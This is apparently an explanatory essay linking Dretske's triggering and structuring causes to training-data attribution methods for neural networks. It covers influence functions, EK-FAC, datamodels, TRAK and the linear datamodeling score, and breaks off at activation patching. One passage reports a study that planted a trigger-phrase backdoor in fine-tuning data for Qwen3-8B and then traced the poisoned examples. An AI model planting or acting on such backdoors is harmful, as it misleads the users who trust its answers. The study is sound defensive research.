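# Training-data attribution as a test of historical explanations of what a model does

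## What did Dretske mean by a structuring cause, and where would one be found in a trained network?

Training-data attribution methods estimate how the examples in a model's training set affected what the trained model does. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a medicine, for instance, such a method can score each training document for its effect on that answer. The explanation of the answer then lies in the model's past. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) analyzed historical explanations of this kind for animals, people and simple instruments, mainly in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished the triggering cause, which sets off a piece of behavior now, from the structuring cause, which earlier made the system respond to that trigger in that way. Training data look like structuring causes of a model's responses. Whether they are, and how much of Dretske's account anyone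 could test by measuring their effects, depends on the details of the distinction.

### Two causes of one event

*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) introduces the distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. To explain that, we have to go back to whoever installed the thermostat.

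The two questions are easier to tell apart when the wiring is odd. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in the thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and current reaches the door's motor. A visitor who knew all of that would still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out in warm weather, or perhaps somebody did it as a joke. Inspecting the circuit more closely might not reveal the reason, since the circuit could be the same in all three cases.

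Dretske kept the distinction in later work, and his handbook chapter *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010) has a section on each kind of explanation. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and hardware and programming conditions are the structuring causes.

Comparing the mouse with the thermostat shows that "structuring cause" is ambiguous. The hardware and the program are there while the cursor moves, whereas the electrician who wired the thermostat may be long dead. Bij de Weg, in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, cites the page of the 1988 book on which Dretske allows both readings: a structuring cause may be the standing conditions that enable one thing to cause another, or the earlier event that produced those conditions. In a trained network, the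 standing condition is a file of numbers, and the earlier event is the long training process that ended before anyone used the file. Because these are so different, it is clearer to keep "structuring cause" for the earlier event or fact and to call the standing condition the structure.

Ludwig points out that the same event can be a triggering cause of one effect and a structuring cause of another, so structuring causes are not a special kind of event. The installer's movements were a triggering cause of the thermostat being connected to the heater. They count as a structuring cause only relative to a later effect and a background condition that effect needs.

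### What the explanation explains

Dretske wanted the distinction in order to explain how there can be, in the words of his book's subtitle, *Reasons in a World of Causes*. Suppose Fred walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Neuroscience may one day account completely for the muscle contractions that took him there, and it is then unclear what is left for the belief to explain.

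Dretske answered that biology explains a movement of the body, while the belief explains a piece of behavior. He used "behavior" to mean the whole process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, and the movement is only the visible end of that process. When Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but this isn't something Bonnie did, because the cause lies outside her.

Someone who asks for an explanation of behavior with this form may want to know what produced C, and through it M, at this moment, or why C leads to M rather than to some other movement or none. A structuring cause is the answer to the second question. It is "the cause of C's causing M", in a phrase of Dretske's that bij de Weg quotes. In Dretske's example, Clyde stands up when the queen enters the room. Her entry explains why he stood up *then*, and his intention to show respect explains why he *stood up* rather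 than doing something else.

Bij de Weg rejects the comparison between a thermostat and a person who stands up for a queen. A queen is a queen only because people treat her as one, so standing up for her helps sustain the fact it responds to. Bij de Weg concludes from this that reasons are not causes at all. The objection is about human reasons, so it does not affect the claim that a thermostat has both triggering and structuring causes, which is the first part of the comparison to establish for a network.

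Many critics had a different complaint, according to Figdor (2003) in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*. They held that Dretske had explained why a *type* of state causes a *type* of movement, but they wanted to know how the content of a state matters on each single occasion. Figdor thinks Dretske's account can be extended to answer them. Structuring causes taken alone are still limited, though, because they explain a single response by explaining the standing disposition it displays.

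### How learning gives an indicator control

An installer wires a thermostat. Dretske made the more ambitious claim that learning can wire a system without an installer, and that what an internal state indicates about the world can be part of why the system is wired that way.

Dretske's basic notion is indication. As Ludwig states it, C indicates that condition F holds if the probability of F, given C and certain fixed background conditions, is one. Lockery and Stich put it more loosely, as a strong or lawful correlation. For practical purposes, an indicator is an internal state that, under normal conditions, occurs only when some outside condition holds. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. If the tree stood in dry country, the ring may also indicate that the year was wet. One state can therefore indicate several things. A car's fuel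 gauge, for example, indicates both the amount of fuel in the tank and the weight pulling on the bolts that hold the tank to the frame.

For Dretske, a state *represents* a condition only if it has the function of indicating that condition. A thermostat's designer gives its metal strip the function of indicating temperature. An animal's internal states must get their functions some other way, and Dretske's standard example is a rat in a cage with a light and a lever.

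At the start of training, some state C of the rat's nervous system occurs when the light is on, but C does not yet make the rat press anything. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. The food depends on both the light and the press. Over repeated trials, C comes to cause the pressing movement M. Lockery and Stich point out that if the food had not depended on the light, the internal indicator of the light would not have become linked to that movement. So the fact that C indicates the light helps explain why C causes M. Dretske calls this process recruitment. By being recruited, C acquires the function of indicating the light, and from then on it can misrepresent. If something produces C in the dark, the rat may still press the lever.

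The rat must also be hungry, and Dretske counts its desire for food as a further part of the explanation. Ludwig reports that Dretske identified a pure desire for some result with the tendency to form such links when a movement brings that result about. Critics have asked whether content that a state acquires in this way can explain anything, and whether an agent with no past could then act for reasons, but the causal account of the rat doesn't depend on the answers.

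In 1989 it was hard to check that story in a nervous system. Lockery and Stich could point to brain states that vary with outside stimuli and to sites whose stimulation produces movements, but they wrote that neurobiologists could say very little about how operant conditioning (learning from the results of one's own movements, as the rat does) connects the two. An artificial network is easier to study because its developers can read every internal number and keep a record of what went into its training.

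### The parts of a trained network

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this function as a long sequence of transformations across many layers, and adds that writing it out in full would explain nothing about what the network does in a specific context.

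A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine what each transformation does. Large models have billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *prompt* is the text that a user supplies. As it passes through the layers, each layer produces intermediate numbers called *activations*, which differ from prompt to prompt.

Before training, the weights are mostly random and the output is noise. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes pre-training, the first stage of training, roughly as follows. The network receives part of a text from its training corpus and guesses the next word. The learning algorithm compares the guess with the actual next word and, if the guess was wrong, adjusts the weights that led to it.

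In practice the correction is a matter of degree. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits a training example, and for language models it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and only a probability of 1 gives zero. The weights therefore shift a little even when the likeliest guess was right. The procedure that shifts them is *gradient descent*. It works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

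θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(z; θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, z for a training example (in practice a batch of them), ℓ for the loss on that example, ∇ℓ for the list of slopes, one per weight, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. Many models then go through further stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward based on people's judgments of the model's answers.

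Since the finished weights depend on the training data D, one can write them as θ(D), and the model's response to a prompt x as

f(x; θ(D)).

The training data are only one candidate for a structuring cause. The weights also depend on their random starting values, the order of the examples, the design of the network and the engineers' choice of loss, so these are candidates too.

Applying Dretske's distinction to these symbols extends his account. Neither he nor the researchers who developed training-data attribution proposed the mapping, so its justification depends on how similar the cases are.

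| Dretske's term | Thermostat | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering cause | The room cools | The light comes on | The prompt x |
| Internal state C | The bent strip | A neural state that indicates the light | Some pattern of activations |
| Output M | The heater starts | The paw presses the lever | The probabilities of the next tokens |
| The structure | The wiring | The link from C to M in the nervous system | The weights θ |
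| Structuring cause | The installer's work | Past trials with light, lever and food | Training on the data D |

The table oversimplifies the model, because a prompt can also be a structuring cause. If a user begins a conversation by asking for every answer in French and then asks about the weather, the question triggers the reply, and the earlier request is part of why the question produces a reply in French. Ludwig's point about relativity covers this case, since the first message is part of the trigger if x is the whole conversation and a structuring cause if x is only the last message. A training example z also has both roles. It triggers a change in the weights at its own step, and through that change it becomes a structuring cause of much later responses. The formula for the step also shows that the size and direction of the change depend on θ_old, and so on all the earlier examples.

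Pre-training also differs somewhat from the rat's situation, because the rat's food depends on what the rat does. In pre-training, the next word of the text is the same whatever the network outputs, although the size of the correction depends on that output. In this respect pre-training is closer to the situation of Pavlov's dogs, whose meat powder followed the bell no matter how they moved. Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat's situation, because the reward depends on an answer the model produced.

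Philosophers have applied related ideas to language models, mostly to decide whether a model's internal states represent anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* looks to the training process for a standard of success, by analogy with reward in animals. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that content can arise through learning and design as well as evolution. The comparison with natural selection seems loose, since gradient descent alters a single network in small steps rather than selecting from a population of rivals. Learning within one animal's life is the better model, and it is the one Dretske relied on.

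Dretske might not have accepted a network as a case of recruitment. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) attributes to him the assumption that a state can govern behavior by its content only if the system acquired that state through appropriate interaction with its environment. The commentary questions this assumption and suggests that builders could load a machine in advance with states destined to become representations. A language model falls between these two cases. Engineers did not install its internal states one by one, but it learned mostly from recorded text, and it is reasonable to doubt that predicting such text is interaction with an environment. The narrower causal question is whether the data made the model respond as it does, and by what route.

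### Four requirements

Suppose that a model which writes computer code reliably closes its brackets. A fully Dretskean explanation would go like this. A bracket stands open in the text (F). Some activation C occurs only when a bracket stands open. C raises the probability of a closing bracket (M). And C came to do so because, in the training data, closing brackets follow open ones, so that a link from C to M lowered the loss. For such an explanation to be true, four things must hold:

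1. Difference: the training data made a difference to the response.
2. History: they did so in this model's own history.
3. Control: they did so by giving an internal state control over the output.
4. Indication: the state gained control because of what it indicated.

A structuring cause in the broad sense has to meet only the conditions of difference and history, and the joker who wired the garage door meets both. If the control condition is also met, the explanation takes Dretske's form and explains why C causes M. It becomes a case of recruitment, in which the information a state carries helps to explain what the state does, only when the indication condition is met as well.

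The requirement of difference can only be tested against a stated alternative. Training on D made a difference if f(x; θ(D)) differs from f(x; θ(D′)), where D′ is some other set of data. Whether it does can depend on the choice of D′. Removing all computer code from the data may well stop the model from closing brackets, while removing one file would probably have no effect. Some features of a response fail the test for every D′. For example, if the software around a model cuts every answer off at 500 tokens, no change to the training data would let an answer run longer.

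An explanation of why a particular model responds as it does has to draw on that model's own history. Two houses may have the same thermostat on the same circuit for different reasons. How electricians usually work is evidence about either house, but it doesn't settle what happened there. Likewise, two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights may both learn to close brackets, but in different ways. Knowing what bracket-filled data usually do to networks of this design is therefore not enough to explain a particular model's response, which depends on what happened in its own training run.

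Data can meet both of these requirements without giving any internal state the relevant kind of control. For example, closing brackets are common in code, so a network trained on a lot of code may come to give them a higher probability everywhere, whether or not one is due. The data would then have changed the response in this model's own history without any indicator of open brackets playing a part. An internal state can, however, share control with other states. As Ludwig observes, the belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to strike back, to plot or to do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. An activation's effect likewise depends on many other activations, so the claim to establish is that C makes a difference to M given the rest of the network's state.

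The requirement of indication is the most demanding, as one of Dretske's examples shows. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sound would have broken the glass without it. Similarly, C might indicate an open bracket and cause the closing one, even though the indication played no part in how C came to have that effect. Suppose that in the training data open brackets occurred almost only in one programming language, and that closing brackets were frequent throughout texts in that language. An activation that indicates open brackets would then also indicate the language. It could have come to influence the output because it indicated the language, with its indication of open brackets playing no part. The finished model's weights and activations might be identical to those of a model in which the indication of open brackets did play a part. The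 difference would lie in which regularity in the data lowered the loss while the link between the activation and the output was forming.

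## How do researchers estimate what a training example did to a model's response?

The simplest alternative to a model's actual training data D is the same data with one example missing. Train one model on all of D, train a second on D without the example z, and give both the same prompt. Comparing their responses takes a number that stands for the response, such as the loss or the log-probability of a particular answer. That number is the *measured behavior*. With the prompt fixed it depends only on the weights, so f(θ) is enough to denote it. The *leave-one-out effect* of z is

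f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D)).

Using this definition to score every example in a set of n means retraining the model n times, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. This is slow even for small models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labeled pictures. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, the kind of processor most developers use to train networks. At that speed, one GPU would need almost ten days to leave out each picture in turn. A large language model may take weeks to train once, on thousands of such processors. Retraining takes a lot of computation even as an occasional check. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar, checking the attributions this way took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

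Most methods therefore estimate an example's effect without retraining the model separately for that example. Researchers can use a model small enough to retrain by hand to see what such an estimate gets right.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model predicts y = θx, with a single weight θ, and its loss on a training point is ½(θx − y)². The training set contains the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6). The total loss is lowest where its slope, the sum of x(θx − y) over the points, is zero. This gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 1 + 12) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 14/6. The measured behavior is the model's prediction at x = 3, which is 7.

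Without (2, 6), both sums are 2 and θ is 1. The prediction falls from 7 to 3, so the leave-one-out effect of (2, 6) is −4. Without one of the two copies of (1, 1), θ is 13/5 and the prediction rises to 7.8, an effect of +0.8.

### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s and 1980s, to neural networks. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average training loss, and removing an example reduces its weight to zero. This weight is fixed by the training objective and is separate from the weights θ that the model learns. An *influence function* is the rate at which the measured behavior starts to change when an example's weight in the loss changes slightly. Researchers can calculate this rate for a finished model without retraining it.

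The derivation starts from the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

Give the example z a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes R(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ). Its minimum lies at some new point θ(ε), which is θ̂ when ε is zero. All slopes vanish at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It records how quickly each slope changes as each weight moves. The second term leaves ∇ℓ(z; θ̂). Solving for the change in the weights gives

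dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂),

and by the chain rule the measured behavior changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which z moves the weights, and ∇f gives the weights on which the response depends. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the data limits that movement, which varies by direction. Koh and Liang tested the effect of dropping this factor on a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every 7 in the training set appeared to lower the classifier's loss on one particular 7, although many of them raised it. With the full formula, the estimates for a ten-digit classifier closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. That classifier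 was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, as the derivation assumes.

### Why the estimate falls short

In the three-point example, n is 3 and H is the average of x², which is 2. The slope of the loss on (2, 6) is 2 × (14/3 − 6) = −8/3. The measured behavior is 3θ, so its gradient is 3. The estimated effect is

(1/3) × 3 × (1/2) × (−8/3) = −4/3,

which puts the prediction without (2, 6) at about 5.67. Retraining gave 3. The estimate has the right sign and a third of the right size.

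Removing the point in two stages shows why the estimate is too small. Halving the weight of (2, 6) lowers the prediction from 7 to 6, and removing the other half lowers it from 6 to 3. The point contributes 4 of the 6 units in Σx², and so most of the resistance to changes in θ, which means θ changes more easily as the point loses weight. The influence function extrapolates from the rate of change at the start, when Σx² is still 6. After the removal Σx² is 2, and using 2 instead of 6 makes the estimate three times as large, which gives exactly −4. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction at an intermediate step, then drops it because it is negligible when ε is tiny.

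The error in an influence estimate depends on the point's leverage, which *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes as a measure of whether the point's input is an outlier among the other inputs. With one weight, leverage is x²/Σx², so (2, 6) has a leverage of 4/6 and each (1, 1) has 1/6. According to *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), the influence estimate in linear regression is always too small by a factor of 1/(1 − leverage). That factor is 3 for (2, 6) and 1.2 for one copy of (1, 1), whose estimate of +0.67 is close to the true +0.8. Because the factor differs between points, the estimates can also rank points in the wrong order. *Most Influential Subset Selection* includes a small data set in which the influence function ranks one point first, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most.

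How much this correction matters depends on how many weights the model has. The leverages in a least-squares regression with no redundant weights add up to the number of weights (here 4/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1). With thousands of points for each weight, a typical leverage is tiny and the correction hardly matters. Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and then we can't assume the correction is small. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a modification of the influence function that takes little extra computation, and reports accurate estimates for such models, where the standard version is less accurate.

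### How EK-FAC made the calculation possible for language models

Neural networks also break the derivation's assumptions that exactly one set of weights has the lowest loss and that training reached it. A large network usually has many equally good sets of weights, and developers normally stop training before they reach any of them. The Hessian H may then have no inverse. Researchers usually fix this by replacing H with G + λI. The Gauss-Newton matrix G approximates H by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights, and adding a positive number λ to each diagonal entry (damping) guarantees an inverse.

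This remedy changes what the formula estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that the result approximates a more local change, in which one starts from the finished weights and raises or lowers the loss on z while penalizing drift in the weights and in the network's outputs on the training data. They acknowledge that influence functions in neural networks match actual retraining poorly, and they expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training.

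The other obstacle was the size of G, which has a row and a column for every weight. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion weights, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Researchers save some computation by multiplying the inverse matrix by ∇f first. This product is the same for every training example, so they compute it once per prompt and then multiply it by each example's gradient. Koh and Liang approximated the product with an iterative algorithm, LiSSA, which often takes thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

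Grosse and colleagues replaced the iteration with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so G splits into one block per layer. That alone isn't enough, because a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. But the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is just the activation at j multiplied by the slope at i, which is how fast the log-probability changes with that output. If activations and slopes vary independently of each other, two small matrices determine the whole block. Matrix A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and matrix S records how the slopes at its outputs vary together. The block is their Kronecker product, formed by multiplying a full copy of S by each entry of A. In this example A and S have a million entries each, and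 inverting them is enough to invert the block.

Activations and slopes are not independent, and the eigenvalue correction reduces the error from assuming they are. A and S together determine a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights and the curvature along each one. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient observed along that direction. Damping then adds λ to each of these averages.

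In the tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. No one had previously applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights. The team's calculations covered only the weights in the multilayer-perceptron part of each layer, only pre-trained models, and only a fraction of the training text. The team measured accuracy against the local change described above, not against retraining from scratch.

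*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC for all its influence scores, as a compromise between speed and quality. A newer approach avoids the inverse. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the single set of finished weights with an average over a probability distribution of nearby weights. So far, their method scales to models of about 3 billion weights and to 50 million tokens of data.

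### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite of avoiding retraining. They trained hundreds of thousands of networks and used statistics to find out which examples had mattered. A *datamodel* is a simple function that predicts the measured behavior from a list of the examples that were in the training set. To build one, they drew a random subset of the data, trained a network on it from scratch and recorded the measured behavior for one target input. After many repetitions they fitted a linear function

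f ≈ w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ,

where mᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient wᵢ is the estimated contribution of example i. The fit minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, because any one prediction probably depends on few of the examples.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. They could reuse these networks for every target picture by recording each network's margin on that picture, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99. The researchers also used the datamodels' coefficients to choose training pictures to remove. For half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 training pictures (0.4 percent of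 the set) and retraining was enough to make networks misclassify the test picture.

A coefficient depends on the size of the subsets. In the three-point example, there are three subsets of two points. Retraining on the two copies of (1, 1) gives a prediction of 3, and retraining on either copy together with (2, 6) gives 7.8. A linear function without the constant w₀ fits all three results exactly if each (1, 1) has a coefficient of 1.5 and (2, 6) has 6.3. For the full set, the same function predicts 9.3, but retraining gives 7. The coefficients describe what a point adds to a training set of two, and a point may add less to a larger set. Ilyas and colleagues found that their datamodels' predictions still correlated with the outputs of networks trained on other kinds of subset, so the dependence need not be this severe in practice.

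A datamodel describes a class of models rather than a particular one, because it is fitted to many networks, each trained separately. The method takes too much computation to use on language models, but it has become a standard of comparison for methods that need less.

### TRAK

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tried to match the accuracy of datamodels with only a handful of trained networks. They first treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values, with the gradient giving how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. An example's gradient then takes the place of x in the three-point model. A gradient has one entry per weight, so they multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. By a theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, this projection very probably leaves the inner products between gradients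 almost unchanged.

After these two steps, the problem is an ordinary logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out approximation. Write φ(z) for the shortened gradient of the target z, and Φ for the matrix whose rows are the shortened gradients of the training examples. The score of training example i is

φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on example i. An example that the network already gets right with near certainty therefore receives a score close to zero. The formula closely resembles the influence function, with (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ in the place of the inverse Hessian, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, classify TRAK as a variant of it. The statisticians' version also divides by one minus a leverage term. Park and colleagues left the division out because it had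 little effect in their experiments.

They then average over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and set the smallest scores to zero. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between training runs, which the data can't explain. In their tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and used less than a hundredth of the computation. Newer methods have since partly replaced TRAK as a complete method, but current software still uses its random projections to compress stored gradients.

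### The linear datamodeling score

Claims about accuracy need a measure, and most researchers now use the *linear datamodeling score*, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. To compute it, draw random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of the examples. Retrain on each subset and record the measured behavior. The method under test makes its own prediction for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

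LDS = Spearman correlation of { f(θ(Sⱼ)) } and { Σ τᵢ over the examples i in Sⱼ },

where τᵢ is the method's score for example i. A value of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the true one. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, trained five networks on each subset and averaged the result over many target inputs.

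The linear datamodeling score depends only on order, so a method can score perfectly and still misjudge the size of every effect. In the three-point example, the influence scores are 4/3 for (2, 6) and −2/3 for each (1, 1), with signs chosen so that a positive score means the point raises the prediction. Their sums over the three subsets of two points are −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and the retrained predictions are 3, 7.8 and 7.8. The order agrees, so the linear datamodeling score is 1, although the estimate for (2, 6) is a third of its true effect. This is a limitation for historical explanations, because someone who wants to know whether a response would have been different without an example needs the size of the effect as well as its rank.

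Adding up scores also loses information about how examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with four groups of training data and a behavior that appears only if training includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, all four groups should get the same score, so the total is the same for training on groups 1 and 2, which does not produce the behavior, as for training on groups 1 and 3, which does. The paper proposes a nonlinear datamodel that makes predictions for subsets directly instead of adding up scores.

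The score also requires a lot of retraining and is noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that random variation between training runs pushes it toward zero. When R runs are averaged per subset, this noise shrinks the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ now stands for the variance due to the noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. With the usual five runs, a true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as about 0.39. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, λ was 0.39 and the distortion was much smaller. Their correction estimates the noise from as few as two runs per subset and subtracts it. It reproduces the usual five-run score with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

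In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the score to compare current methods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets, and averaged the score over 50 test passages. EK-FAC scored 0.257. TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large training sets, scored 0.184. SOURCE, which approximates the training run in a few segments, scored 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire run, scored 0.983. So the methods practical for large models recover only a modest part of what retraining would show, even on a small model. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. However, MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from inside the training run, and the developers of many open models publish only the final weights. For those models, outsiders can apply the two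 methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Behavior, intervention and process

A method with a low score may be estimating its target badly, or it may have a target other than the effect of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that researchers often mistake a difference in targets for an error of approximation. In their account, an influence score has a definite meaning only after three choices. The *behavior* B is the number that one measures. The *intervention* is what one does to the training example, such as removing it or increasing its weight. The *counterfactual training process* is the procedure that turns this intervention into an altered model. The influence of example k on the response to a query q is then the average value of

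B(q; altered model) − B(q; actual model).

Their table of methods shows how much the usual choices differ:

| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Query readout | Add an auxiliary loss | One update step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Increase the example's weight | One update step |
| Trajectory-based | Query loss | Increase the example's weight | Sum over the training trajectory |
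| Influence functions | Query loss | Increase the weight infinitesimally | Local re-optimization |
| Leave-one-out | Query behavior | Remove the example | Retraining |

Feature similarity compares the network's internal features for the query with those for the training example. Li and colleagues include it because the comparison equals the effect of one artificial training step on a simple linear readout of those features. A researcher could therefore correctly report a similarity score as an "influence", but few readers would guess the definition being used. Of the four training processes in the table, only retraining produces a model whose training history differs from beginning to end. One update step and local re-optimization both start from the finished model and change it a little, so their results are evidence about the model's history only if that small change resembles what the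 example did during training.

In the three-point example, the influence function gives exactly the rate at which the prediction changes for an infinitesimal change in the weight of (2, 6). The estimate of 5.67 is wrong only as an answer to what would happen if the point were absent.

Li and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to test how much each choice matters. They used a form of logistic regression with a single best solution so they could compute the altered models accurately. In each of three repetitions, they ranked 1,000 training examples by influence on each of 1,000 queries, changed one of the three choices, and ranked the examples again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of example pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

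Changing the behavior from the loss on the query to the *logit* of the correct class (the raw score the network computes before converting scores into probabilities) gave a τ of 0.408, so about 30 percent of the pairs switched places. This can happen when an example raises the correct class's logit but raises a rival's even more. Changing the intervention mattered less. Rankings by removal and by a very small increase in weight had a τ of 0.980, which fell to 0.771 with a large increase. Changing the process mattered most. The rankings from one update step and from local re-optimization were almost unrelated, with a τ of 0.043.

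Some changes are less disruptive. Using five update steps instead of one gave 0.957, and replacing the loss with a "soft margin" changed nothing, because each is a fixed function of the other. A check on a small neural network with CIFAR-10 images gave similar results for behavior and process. The results for the intervention were much worse, with agreement between removing an example and increasing its weight close to zero.

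The choice of behavior to measure also affected how well attribution worked on a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 school science questions. They had planted a backdoor in 500 of them. Each of these contained a certain kind of phrase under a certain kind of heading, and its training answer was wrong after a correct explanation. They then tried to find the 500 planted examples using TracIn, a trajectory-based method, and graded each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.104 when the measured behavior was the loss on the explanation, 0.481 when it was the loss on the whole response, and 0.872 when it was the logit of the answer. TRAK scored no higher than 0.193 with any of the measures they tried.

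To check that the highest-ranked examples caused the backdoor, they removed the top 10 percent of examples in the ranking based on the answer's logit and fine-tuned the model again. This reduced how often the trigger produced the wrong answer from 80.9 percent to 5.3 percent. Removing the planted examples instead reduced it to 5.0 percent.

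## What does retraining on different data explain that the activations behind one output do not?

An experimenter studying a model's response f(x; θ(D)) can change either the prompt x or the training data D while keeping the other fixed. Changing D requires retraining the model, but the weights θ(D) stay the same if the experimenter changes only x or an activation between x and the output. Researchers use "attribution" for methods that estimate the effects of either kind of change.

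The three-point regression model shows how these effects differ. Removing (2, 6) and retraining lowers its prediction at x = 3 from 7 to 3. Changing the input from 3 to 2 while keeping the weight at 7/3 lowers the prediction to 4.67. Making both changes lowers it to 2.

| Training data | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three points | 7 | 4.67 |
| Without (2, 6) | 3 | 2 |

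Each row shows what the input does in one finished model. With all three points in the data, lowering the input by one unit lowers the prediction by 2.33. Without (2, 6), the same change lowers the prediction by only 1. So (2, 6) is part of the reason the input's effect is as large as it is. This has the form of an answer to Dretske's question of why C leads to M. Changing the input of a finished model measures the effect but doesn't explain why it is that large.

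### The Dallas prompt

Researchers often change a language model's activations rather than its prompt, because they want to know what happens between the prompt and the answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the usual technique, *activation patching*, as three runs of the same model. The first run uses the prompt "The capital of France is", and the experimenter stores the activations. The second uses "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". The third repeats the prompt about Germany, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the first run. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, that component carries information about the country that the model uses to answer.

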